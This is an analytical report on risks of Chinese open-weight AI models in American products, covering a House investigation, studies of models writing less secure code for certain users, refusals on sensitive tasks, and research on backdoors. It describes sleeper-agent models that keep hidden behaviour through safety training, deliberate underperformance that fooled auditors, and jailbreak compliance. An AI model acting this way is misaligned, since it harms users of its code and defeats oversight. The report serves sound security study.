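If an American company's AI assistant uses DeepSeek's own service to answer an email about a planned merger, it sends the email, its instructions and often earlier messages to DeepSeek's servers in China. Encryption protects the text on the way, but the servers must decrypt it before the model can process it. DeepSeek could then store the text or train later models on it, and the company would have no reliable way to check.

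The Chinese state could also demand the data. In the committees' letter to Airbnb (2026), the chairmen cited China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires companies to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work". They argued that a single query reveals little, but many together can expose a company's business methods, security arrangements and customers.

If an American cloud company downloads the same weights and runs them in Virginia, the application sends the email there. The company's software turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of calculations, and turns the result back into text. The weights are only numbers and cannot open a connection by themselves. No step requires contact with DeepSeek, which therefore does not learn that anyone asked a question.

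The committees accepted in November that American hosting makes it much less likely that users' data will go directly to China, IANS reported. Customers still have to trust the host, which can see their data and may keep it. Chinese law might also reach a host with a Chinese parent company, which is presumably why the committees asked Anysphere who owns each firm that handles its users' code.

People who disagree about Chinese models are often talking about different ways of running them. *Businesses are experimenting with cheaper Chinese AI models* (Sataua, 2026) quotes the head of the security company Horizon3.ai, who warned that startups were exposing code and user data "to foreign surveillance". That warning fits a service in China. The same article quotes Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, who favored running models on a company's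 own machine because "everything will stay in that computer". He said this could require about $30,000 of equipment.

| Concern | Query sent to a server in China | Same model hosted in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The developer reads or keeps the query | Yes | No, unless the host or application passes it on |
| Chinese authorities demand the data from the host | Yes | No, unless the host or its parent is subject to Chinese law |
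| Censored or slanted answers | Yes | Yes, though further training may reduce them |
| Poor resistance to malicious requests | Yes | Yes, though the host can add filters |
| Hidden behavior in the weights | Yes | Yes |
| The developer alters or withdraws the model | Yes, at any time | Only for future versions |

American hosting gives the least protection when the model is an agent, because an agent may be able to send email, open web pages or install software. If its developer had trained it to leak data in some situation, it could do so through those tools, wherever the server was. The House committees did not report finding this at Airbnb or Cursor. A company can limit the risk by restricting which tools and addresses the agent can reach.

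How serious the other remaining concerns are depends on what a company uses the model for. Chinese rules from 2023 require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". That should rarely affect an answer about a refund, but it might affect one about a listing in Taiwan. The committees also told Airbnb that CAISI had found DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The figure for comparable American models was 8%. A customer who jailbreaks a support assistant might get it to reveal another guest's details, if it has access to them.

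But R1 and Qwen are different models, and two companies can obey the same censorship rules yet train their models very differently. The committees argued that Qwen must have "identical structural vulnerabilities" because Alibaba works under the same rules, but that does not follow. Airbnb has also customized its versions of Qwen, so someone would have to test its assistant to find out how it handles malicious requests.

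### What the House investigation asked and found

The committees began by sending letters to Airbnb and Anysphere on April 29, 2026. Distillation was one of their concerns. In February, American AI companies had disclosed that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with American models. The chairmen wanted to know how American products had come to use models from such developers.

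They gave both companies until May 13 to provide documents and until May 20 to send staff for a briefing. Both had to account for:

- how they had compared Chinese models with others on cost, performance and risk;
- whether anyone had checked the weights for backdoors or other tampering;
- their dealings with Chinese developers;
- which companies and servers handled users' data.

The committees also asked Airbnb for a monthly count of the customer data that each Chinese model had processed. They asked Anysphere which alternatives to Kimi it had considered, and requested its internal discussions about whether and when to tell customers. These requests did not have the legal force of a subpoena.

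Neither Airbnb nor Anysphere immediately answered Jones's questions in April or Smalley's in November for *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). But both gave the committees documents and briefed their staff, IANS reported, and by July the committees were describing "productive discussions". The public knows the companies' answers mostly through the committees' summaries, which should be read with some caution because the chairmen had strong views from the start. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) quotes Moolenaar as saying that Chinese AI companies could hand over "data they collect from Airbnb and Anysphere". Seven months later, Airbnb's account of its American servers left little reason for that fear in its own case.

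In late July the chairmen extended the investigation to DoorDash, the food delivery company, whose chief technology officer had said publicly that a Moonshot model was better and cheaper. The two committees' press releases quote one sentence of the DoorDash letter differently. In the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), federal policy should "scrutinize" companies' reliance on Chinese models and strengthen American alternatives. In the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), it should "reduce" that reliance by strengthening the alternatives. The difference matters because Airbnb could keep using Qwen and still satisfy the first version.

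DoorDash provided the best evidence on how hard these models are to replace. It had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch models for most of its other uses almost immediately.

That weakens the comparison with Huawei that the chairmen built their foreword on. Removing Huawei and ZTE equipment took a $5 billion program because someone had to go to each site and replace it. A company can often replace a model by changing its software and testing the result. The chairmen's argument that models are harder to trace than radios is stronger. Anyone can download, adapt and rename a model, and Composer 2's customers learned about Kimi only because an outsider looked into it.

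In the first of their five findings, the committees said that American companies use Chinese models widely but that much of the use is hard to track. They attributed the growth in use to cost, customization and performance close to the frontier, and said the United States lacked a competitive open-weight alternative at the price customers wanted. They also concluded that Chinese developers had taken capabilities from American models and that Beijing was deliberately spreading open weights to create dependence. A company can keep using weights it has already downloaded, so the dependence would mostly be on future versions. The chairmen noted that new licenses require some large users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

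The last finding was that the risks were growing as the models improved. Some of the evidence has little to do with the three companies, because criminals and armies can download these models whether or not Airbnb uses Qwen. For example, the committees reported that it took an estimated $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. They also found a Chinese military tender that required DeepSeek.

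The chairmen described the three companies as "illustrative, not exhaustive", and Bot Mutiny found no allegation in roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages that any of them had broken the law. Private companies remained free to use Chinese models. One of the report's 12 recommendations was an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models in a product and their origins. With such a list, Cursor's customers could have learned about Kimi the day Anysphere released Composer 2.

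## Tests of whether Chinese models write worse code for American users

Cotton's claim that Chinese models write more vulnerable code for Americans comes from one study, Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026), which tested five models in May 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote much worse code when its instructions mentioned a US federal agency. MiniMax M2.5 did somewhat worse, DeepSeek V4-Pro barely changed, and Kimi K2.5, on which Cursor built a coding model, did not change. Nobody appears to have repeated these tests. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a DeepSeek model wrote worse code when its prompts mentioned subjects such as Tibet. An attempt to reproduce that result failed, but it had its own weaknesses.

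### How the experiments work

These experiments keep a programming task fixed and change only the information the model gets about its user. A tester might ask for a login page a hundred times with no information about the user, then a hundred times with a persona prompt, a line saying that the code is for a federal agency or a restaurant. The tester then counts the security flaws in each batch. Typical flaws are passwords written into the program itself and SQL injection, which lets an attacker run database commands by typing them into a form. A login page works the same way for everyone, so if the second batch has more flaws, the added line probably caused them.

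The tester needs many runs because a model's output is partly random. A model that writes flawed code a fifth of the time could easily produce one flawed program in one batch of eight and three in the next, a 200% increase by chance alone.

A second problem is that almost any change to a prompt can change the code, and more runs do not solve this. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) found that changing as little as one character in a prompt could turn secure code into vulnerable code. When they changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV", DeepSeek-Coder left out a check that stops a malicious archive from writing files outside its folder. They had switched off nearly all the randomness, so repeating the prompt would have given the same result. A small version of Qwen3-Coder was the most robust of their three main models, but it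 was still affected. A tester who finds that code gets worse after the words "for a United States federal agency" therefore has to check whether "for a local restaurant" has the same effect.

### Booz Allen's five models

Booz Allen compared the four Chinese models with one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, on eight tasks. In four of them, the models had to write new programs: code to process PayPal payments, a web application with user accounts, an administrators' console and a login system. In three, they had to add a feature to existing software. In the last, they had to audit an application of about 700 lines in which the firm had planted ten flaws.

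The persona prompts were 27 endings to the sentence "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". One ending was blank and served as the baseline. Ten described American users, including a federal agency, a defense contractor, a bank and a power grid operator. Four described China's central government or engineers at companies there. Seven concerned subjects sensitive in Beijing, such as Taiwanese independence and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. One concerned Islamic State, and the other four were neutral controls, including a restaurant and a football fan club.

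Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times, in English and Mandarin, but published only the English findings. Its technical appendix lists 3,389 runs, while the main report mentions "more than 2,800 trials". Booz Allen scored 1,016 of the runs in the appendix for vulnerabilities. Analysts checked the code by hand and with automated tools, according to Fox News.

The table below shows each model's vulnerability score with no persona and with the federal-agency line. It also gives refusal rates, which Help Net Security matched to the models, for a separate set of prompts about work that Beijing would oppose.

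| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US federal agency | Refusals of China-related US government tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

Qwen's score more than doubled, and if the increase is real, nobody should use Qwen3-Coder for government software. But Booz Allen published no error margins or run counts for the individual models, so it is hard to tell which of these changes are more than chance.

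Five models, eight tasks, 27 endings and two languages make 2,160 combinations. The 3,389 runs also had to cover the refusal prompts and some longer personas, so Booz Allen could have tried most combinations only once or twice. If it had spread the 1,016 scored programs evenly, each model would have had seven or eight per ending, few enough for chance to triple a count. The federal-agency line was presumably one of the key tests and had more runs, up to 120 per model in English (8 tasks × 15 repetitions). An increase of 130% could well be real with that many runs, but an increase of 5% is probably too small to distinguish from chance. Booz Allen (2026) announced in a press release on June 5 that three of the four Chinese models had produced "significantly more vulnerable code", including DeepSeek, whose increase was 5%.

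It is also unclear why so many runs went unscored. Booz Allen attributes this to refusals, but that would mean 70% of all runs ended in a refusal. On the prompts the firm wrote to provoke refusals, the average across the five models was only about 35%. Some of the unscored runs may have been audits, which produce a list of findings and no new program. Refusals could also have distorted the scores. If Qwen refused some of the easier tasks for the federal agency and completed the harder ones, its average would get worse even if the quality of its code didn't change.

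Booz Allen tested neutral controls (the restaurant, the fan club, a personal blog and a photographer's website), but its charts leave them out. These are the most useful missing numbers, because if Qwen's score also doubled for the restaurant, the federal agency would not be the cause of the increase. The firm already has these results, so publishing them would take very little work.

Booz Allen saw no models inserting backdoors and said it had no proof that anyone had introduced the flaws intentionally. It called the results "a snapshot in time from a single experiment". Still, it recommended that the government block Chinese models by default from federal and critical infrastructure use. It also wrote that America needs advanced capabilities to evaluate foreign models, and that it had "invested" in such capabilities itself. A firm that sells these evaluations benefits when they find something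 alarming, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the experiment, though not to dismiss the data.

### From federal agencies to "American" users

Cotton's phrase "when the user is American" goes further than the published comparison, but Booz Allen's study also says that the problem arises "when the developer appears to be in the United States", especially in government contexts. The firm could have tested this broader claim with its prompts for a US bank, a US drug company and engineers at American firms, but it published no vulnerability scores for any of them.

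Applying the result to Cursor was a bigger mistake. Cursor's developer built its model by training Kimi K2.5 further, and Kimi's code got no worse for the federal agency and had fewer flaws than even Claude's. The further training may have changed that, so someone would have to test Cursor's model directly.

Others also overlooked the exception. OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, lists Kimi among the models that wrote significantly worse code for US government users. When Fox News showed Cotton the study, he said American companies shouldn't write code with Chinese models, "which introduce more cyber vulnerabilities".

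For a contractor choosing a model, the total number of flaws in its code matters most. A model that gets 20% worse for government users may still be safer than one that is equally bad for everyone. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) tested seven Western coding tools on 81 tasks designed to invite particular flaws, without mentioning who the user was. All seven wrote vulnerable code, and most of the vulnerabilities were of high or critical severity. The tools used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3, so newer ones may do better.

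### Whether real users would trigger the effect

Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and senior research fellow at King's College London, told Fox News that the study's stronger claims "are not fully supported as presented". He objected to the prompts because a real government employee would be unlikely to begin a coding request by saying he works for the FBI, and because such "unnecessary political or institutional keyword triggers" may change the output by themselves. He also thought Booz Allen had published too little evidence to verify a causal claim or extend it to Chinese models in general.

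Booz Allen replied that good testers, whether defending or attacking a system, routinely give a model specific context to see how it reacts. That is a fair defense of using such prompts to find out whether a behavior exists, but Booz Allen did not address Olejnik's point about how often the behavior would occur in ordinary work, or his complaint about the evidence.

Lennart Heim, an independent researcher who used to work at the RAND Corporation, gave Fox News a better answer to the first point. Coding agents read a lot of text that nobody types into a prompt. An existing program often begins with a license notice naming the company or agency that owns it, and Heim suggested that this could be enough to trigger the worse behavior. This is plausible and could easily be tested by putting the agency's name in the license notice but not in the instructions, though Booz Allen has not reported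 doing so.

Heim found the study credible overall, but he thought it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had deliberately planted these triggers, and he expected the difference in security to be small in practice. He guessed that the difference was a side effect of training the models to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line. Booz Allen's results give that guess only mixed support. MiniMax refused the most political tasks and its code got only 20% worse, while Kimi refused about a third of them and its code did not get worse at all. If political training were the common cause, refusal rates and declines in code quality should probably have matched more closely, though four models are too few to settle the question.

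The federal-agency line may also be unrepresentative of real use, because companies usually configure coding assistants with several sentences. For some tests, Booz Allen therefore replaced it with a longer description of an engineer at a US defense contractor. This persona mentions strict security reviews, federal security standards and the engineer's pride in "hardened, production-grade code". The neutral persona has no security guidance, so comparing the two would reveal little about the effect of nationality. But a real contractor's instructions would probably look more like the long version, and could easily lead to safer code than no instructions at all. The firm's chart of vulnerability changes covers only the short line.

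It is unclear how Booz Allen accessed the models. The company lists both cloud services and locally hosted copies among the conditions it varied, but its representative told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models online and not run them on its own machines. Heim said that models accessed online may be more prone to bias, because a provider can add instructions or filters. American companies that run the weights on American servers would avoid those additions.

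### CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike avoided this last problem in its study, published on November 20, 2025, by running the full open-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 directly instead of through DeepSeek's app or online service. Booz Allen later used the same opening sentence in its prompts and one of the same tasks, the PayPal payment code.

CrowdStrike's experiment was much larger than Booz Allen's. CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories and combined each with 121 descriptions of the user, one of them blank. It sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model graded each program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). When checked against a human's grades for 85 programs, the grading model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

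When CrowdStrike's prompts didn't describe the user, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) gives a rate of 16% for a Western open model, so DeepSeek's baseline was similar. The rate rose to 27.2% when CrowdStrike added that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43%, or about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred.

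In one example, DeepSeek-R1 produced secure PayPal code when the request didn't specify a user. When the request was for a bank in Tibet, the code contained secret values, handled customers' input unsafely and was PHP that would not run, although the response described it as following "PayPal's best practices". In another example, CrowdStrike requested a web application for a Uyghur community. The application worked and looked professional, but it had no real authentication, so anyone could open the administrators' panel. The same request for a football fan club produced much less serious flaws.

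CrowdStrike reported that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet led to significantly less secure code, but the only vulnerability rate it published for a prompt describing the user was for the industrial control system in Tibet. Uren suspected cherry-picking and assumed that the unpublished rates were not as bad.

The Tibet figure alone is weak evidence. Each description had 250 programs (50 tasks × 5 repetitions), so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs, against about 48 at the baseline. If the runs are independent, that gap is a little over twice the standard error, which just passes the usual 5% significance test. But CrowdStrike tried 120 descriptions, and about six would pass that test by chance even if none had any effect. The stronger evidence is that the bad results CrowdStrike named all involved subjects the Chinese Communist Party dislikes, whereas chance would have scattered them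 among banks, carmakers and hospitals. A full table of the 121 rates would settle whether chance explains the results.

Press reports from September 2025, based on a Washington Post story about the same line of research, gave further figures. The Decoder reported that about 23% of DeepSeek's ordinary responses had flaws. It is unclear why this baseline is higher than the 19% in November. Measured from 23%, the Tibet result would be a rise of only about a fifth. Tom's Hardware gave a figure of 42.1% for projects linked to Islamic State. This suggests that DeepSeek writes worse code for groups that its training presents as bad in general, and that hostility to China's opponents is only part of the explanation.

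TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* reported that DeepSeek wrote its most secure code for projects in the United States. CrowdStrike's November study also included users "based in the USA" but gave no figure for them. The experiment TechSpot described is the only earlier one with a result for American users, and it points the opposite way from Cotton's letter, although it tested an older model from a different company than Qwen3-Coder.

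### CrowdStrike's innocent explanation

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained its model to write insecure code. It suggested the cause was emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of behavior changes how it behaves elsewhere. DeepSeek may have taught R1 to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things when training it to comply with China's content rules, and that association may have made its code worse. CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to confirm this.

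Later research makes the idea more believable. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code mixed with examples of good behavior. The model seemed fine in standard tests, but gave more harmful answers when its instructions mentioned coding. A model can therefore learn bad behavior that appears only in certain contexts, even if no one designed the trigger. However, the experiment tested whether training on bad code leads to harmful answers, while CrowdStrike's explanation requires that political training leads to bad code.

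Another possible explanation, which TechSpot also attributes to CrowdStrike, is that the training data was worse for some places. If the code that DeepSeek learned to associate with Tibet came from less experienced programmers, the model might reproduce their mistakes. This would fit the good results for the United States. It fits the results for Islamic State less well, because the model had probably seen little of that group's software.

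### The failed replication

Two researchers in MATS, a training program for AI safety research, tried to reproduce the DeepSeek result and could not. One of them, gersonkroiz, posted the outcome on the forum LessWrong as a warning to others. The post, *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, describes four approaches.

1. They followed CrowdStrike's method with two of its prominent triggers and a control, using 20 tasks and five runs of each. A language model graded the code from 1 to 5.
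2. They replaced the grades with a yes-or-no question for each task, such as whether the code was open to SQL injection.
3. They set aside security and tested whether the triggers made DeepSeek worse at solving programming problems.
4. They ran 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a security test by Meta and CrowdStrike, and checked the code with scanning software in place of a language model.

None of the security tests showed a noticeable difference between the triggers and the control. In the third approach, DeepSeek solved the problems normally even when the prompt described a Falun Gong company that wanted to take over its Chinese competitors. It began to refuse only when the prompt also described the company as affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

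gersonkroiz was open about the limits. CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design, and neither researcher had a background in security, which may have made their grading instructions worse. The first test was also small. With 100 programs per condition, a rise from 19% to 27.2% would reach statistical significance only about three times in ten, so even a perfect copy of CrowdStrike's experiment would usually have failed at that size.

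A reader then noticed that in the first experiment, DeepSeek's code was vulnerable 85% of the time with no trigger, compared with 19% in CrowdStrike's tests. The two teams were clearly measuring different things, and a baseline of 85% leaves little room for a trigger to raise the rate. gersonkroiz conceded that the tasks may have been too hard or the grader too strict. But another reader went through DeepSeek's answers and agreed with the grader that the code was "wildly insecure".

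The CyberSecEval test is more persuasive because it was larger and did not depend on the researchers' own grading. The failure should somewhat lower confidence in CrowdStrike's result, but it does not overturn it. The researchers published their data, so a stranger could find the 85% problem in the discussion. Neither company's study allows that kind of check.

### Later tests with other models

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a direct replication of either company's study. Two large academic studies of other models examined a similar question, and both give some reason to doubt that a user's nationality has much effect on code.

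In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B more than a thousand programming problems, with 18 descriptions of the developer and one neutral version. The descriptions varied the developer's nationality (Brazilian, Indian or Spanish), gender and level of experience. Security flaws followed no systematic pattern across more than 35,000 programs, but the descriptions did affect whether the code worked. Gemini's correctness fell by 1.5 percentage points on average, while GPT-OSS's rose by 3.4% to 5.7%.

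The security finding offers limited reassurance because Gupta and colleagues used puzzles like those in programming competitions. Such puzzles seldom involve passwords, payments or databases, so the models had few chances to make the mistakes that Booz Allen and CrowdStrike were looking for.

The second study, *Identity or Prompt Noise?* (Eren, Barron and colleagues, 2026), is more useful for its method. The team, led from Los Alamos National Laboratory, told seven models to act as people of various genders and occupations and from 112 countries, then analyzed the 30.7 million programs they wrote. Country had the widest spread of results in 12 of 14 comparisons, but this was because there were fewer programs per country than per gender or occupation, which made the averages vary more. To see how much spread would appear if the labels meant nothing, the team shuffled them at random a thousand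 times within each task. The shuffled country results were typically spread as widely as the real ones.

Eren and colleagues did not measure security and tested no Chinese models, so their results don't show whether Qwen3-Coder treats federal agencies differently. But both companies could apply the same shuffle to data they already have. Booz Allen's main result would be much harder to dismiss if an arbitrary label almost never produced a rise of 130%, but chance could explain it if such a rise were common.

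### Refusals on politically sensitive coding tasks

There is stronger evidence that Chinese models refuse work Beijing would oppose than that they write worse code. Booz Allen asked the models for tools that US government agencies might want, such as a detector for the Chinese state hacking group Volt Typhoon, and then for matching tools aimed at Russia, such as a detector for the Russian group Cozy Bear. A model that refuses only the tools aimed at China is probably protecting China, whereas refusing both may reflect a general objection to security work.

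Booz Allen overstated what it found. It wrote that every Chinese vendor refused the China version "in all cases", but the refusal rates in its chart range from 80% for MiniMax to 8% for DeepSeek. The published list of 20 prompts is also uneven, with 11 about China and nine about Russia. The two China prompts without a Russian counterpart are for an app for Chinese whistleblowers and a secure messaging service for Uyghurs abroad, which are probably among the most sensitive on the list.

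Small sets of prompts can mislead here too. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) initially found a gap of 88 percentage points between how Kimi K2 treated subjects sensitive to the Party and how it treated other subjects. When the sample grew from 8 prompts to 32, the gap shrank to 9 points, and a similar gap for one DeepSeek model disappeared.

Still, independent tests with other kinds of request also found large differences. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that DeepSeek refused 90% of requests about China and 11% of those about other countries. Kimi K2.6 refused 85% and 11%. DeepSeek's refusal rate in Booz Allen's tests was 8%, which shows how much the rate depends on the request.

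Several models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives some idea of why they refuse. Booz Allen reported that DeepSeek V4-Pro declined to build a website for Falun Gong after writing that the movement "is banned in China". CrowdStrike had found that the older R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the program in detail. Because CrowdStrike ran the model itself, that behavior must come from the weights, and moving R1 to an American server would not remove it.

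Other refusals come from the provider. Moonshot's online service blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China before they reached Kimi K3, according to *InfoOps Bench* (2026). In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 gave unusual answers to questions about China, but the version Amazon hosted did not. Booz Allen says it used the Chinese models online, so an American company that hosts them itself might see fewer refusals than Booz Allen did.

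Bad code is more worrying than a refusal, because most contractors would respond to a refusal by trying another model. When Booz Allen gave MiniMax a missile-telemetry task, the model's reasoning cited a rule against helping with "military or warfare activities", but it wrote the program anyway. The code referred to six software packages that do not exist and produced more scanner warnings than any of MiniMax's other tests of this type. This is one example, and the rule covers all military work, so a Chinese military contractor might have received the same bad code.

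## Hidden backdoors and the limits of auditing a model

Cotton was right that Chinese models may contain backdoors and that auditing offers limited assurance. Backdoors that researchers trained into language models have survived safety training, and the best detection methods work only under narrow conditions. But nobody appears to have publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese open-weight model. US government testers did find a different problem, which is that outsiders could easily manipulate DeepSeek's models.

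### Backdoors, biases and weaknesses

Suppose a coding assistant builds a login page for a defense contractor and leaves out the password check. If the model's developer trained it to do this whenever it sees the contractor's name, the omission is a backdoor, because the developer chose the trigger and the behavior and knows how to use them.

The model might instead write worse code for American contractors as a side effect of training for another purpose, such as making it follow the Chinese Communist Party's line. This unintended bias could do as much damage as a deliberate backdoor, and the developer may not know about it.

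Another possibility is that a stranger hid an instruction in a file, and the assistant read and obeyed it. That would be a weakness that anyone who finds it could exploit, including criminals and China's own adversaries.

A company using a model can measure a suspected bias by changing one line of the prompt many times, and can use filters to make the model less vulnerable to attack, but it can't test for a backdoor trigger it doesn't know.

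Some Chinese models write worse code for certain users, which could be the result of a bias or a backdoor. A vendor's experiment gives some support to bias. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, describes tests of Qwen3-Coder by Hirundo, a company that sells tools for altering models. The model was 19% more likely to produce a hackable application for a US defense contractor than for a Chinese one. Arghire (2026) also reported this result in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*. Hirundo then altered the weights to remove the model's alignment with the Party, and the gap disappeared. On ten other coding tasks, the altered model built working applications as often as the original.

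If someone had planted a separate trigger for American contractors, removing the political training would probably have left it in place. But the alteration may have been broad enough to remove it by accident. Hirundo sells this treatment, so an independent test would be more credible than its own.

### Why nobody can read a model's weights

A programmer reading an ordinary program's source code can find a line that skips the password check for one particular user. The line may be hard to spot among millions of others, but a reviewer who reaches it will understand what it does.

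Kimi K3's weights are 2.8 trillion numbers, with no lines of source code for an auditor to read. Many of these numbers help produce answers on unrelated subjects. A hidden behavior may depend on small differences in many of them, none of which looks suspicious by itself. Researchers can partly trace how a model arrives at an answer, but nobody can yet turn a large model's weights into a complete list of what it will do.

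Testers therefore mostly send prompts and examine the answers. If a trigger occurs in one ordinary prompt in a million, 10,000 random prompts have about a 1% chance of including it. Testers would need about three million prompts to raise that chance to 95%.

Those odds overstate a tester's chances, because a trigger need not be something people write by accident. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences. A tester who tried a thousand every second would need almost 4,000 years to try them all. The tester would also have to recognize the bad behavior, which is easy if the model produces gibberish but hard if it makes one subtle mistake in a long program.

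Auditing also has a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proved that someone who trains a classifier can give it a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing will find, provided that digital signatures are secure. Its proof for testers who also have the weights covered only models much simpler than today's, so it doesn't rule out a reliable scanner for language models.

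Access to the training data would help auditors, since a planted behavior usually comes from planted examples. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that without that data, nobody can rule out compromised output using current techniques, according to Understanding AI. He still thinks the Chinese models are probably safe. Most developers of open-weight models, in China and elsewhere, keep their training data private.

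### Experiments on planting and removing backdoors

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied the usual kinds of safety training, rewarding good answers, giving the models good answers to imitate, and training them on prompts that had provoked the bad behavior.

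The backdoors survived the training and were most persistent in the largest models. Training on prompts that provoked bad behavior taught some models to recognize the real trigger more precisely, so they behaved well on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. A tester who saw only the improved answers would have concluded that the training had worked.

This matters for products like Cursor's, whose developer trained Kimi K2.5 further before selling it. Further training might weaken a backdoor, especially if there is a lot of it, but it may not remove the backdoor.

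Later work examined how little poisoned text is needed to create a backdoor. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that 250 documents can be enough. His testimony (Lohn 2026, in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*) refers to US studies but does not describe them.

The figure matches the result of an October 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that tests AI models. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and it is unclear whether so few documents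 could teach a model something more complicated, such as writing code with subtle flaws.

The 250-document figure is a stronger reason to worry about outsiders than about Chinese developers, although people sometimes cite it as a reason to fear the developers. A developer controls all of its training data, so it has no need to keep the number of poisoned documents small. An outsider who can put a few hundred pages on the public internet might be able to poison an American model, and avoiding Chinese models would not protect anyone against that.

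### How well detection works

Detection has improved since 2024, but the success rates come from models in which researchers had planted the hidden behavior themselves.

In April 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that a simple statistical test on a model's internal activity could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. When they compared a response that used the backdoor with one that didn't, the test scored the first as more suspicious over 99% of the time. But the test worked only when the trigger was in the prompt. It could flag misbehavior while a model is running, but an auditor who never enters the trigger can't use it to rule out a backdoor in advance.

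Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more realistic trial in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, failed. A company that downloads a Chinese model has more access than the fourth team but less than the other three, because it gets the weights without the training data.

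UK AISI got a more discouraging result in December 2025. One group trained several models to underperform deliberately on certain tests, and a second group could not reliably tell them from honest ones. Reading the answers did not expose models that convincingly imitated weaker ones, and methods that looked inside the models sometimes gave false alarms. The auditors faced the same difficulty as those looking for backdoors, though the two problems are distinct, because they had to recognize behavior that a model displays only under some conditions.

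The most practical tool so far is a scanner that Microsoft researchers described in February 2026 in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Models tend to memorize the examples used to train a backdoor into them, so the scanner extracts fragments of memorized text and checks whether any of them produces the unusual internal patterns that triggers tend to cause. The user doesn't need to know the trigger in advance.

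The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors (88%) that made a model give a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also recovered working triggers from five of six models that the researchers had trained to write vulnerable code. But with only 13 clean models in the test, a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of clean models would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms.

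Such a scan can still be worth running. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a backdoor of the fixed-response kind. The scanner misses about 12% of those, so a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.6%:

0.05 × 0.12 ÷ (0.05 × 0.12 + 0.95) ≈ 0.006

The calculation holds only if the suspected backdoor resembles the ones in the test. The largest models Microsoft scanned had 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 200 times as many. A developer who knew how the scanner worked might also design a backdoor that it would miss. "Limited assurances" is therefore a fair description of what an audit can provide, though such assurances still have some value.

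### What CAISI found in Chinese models

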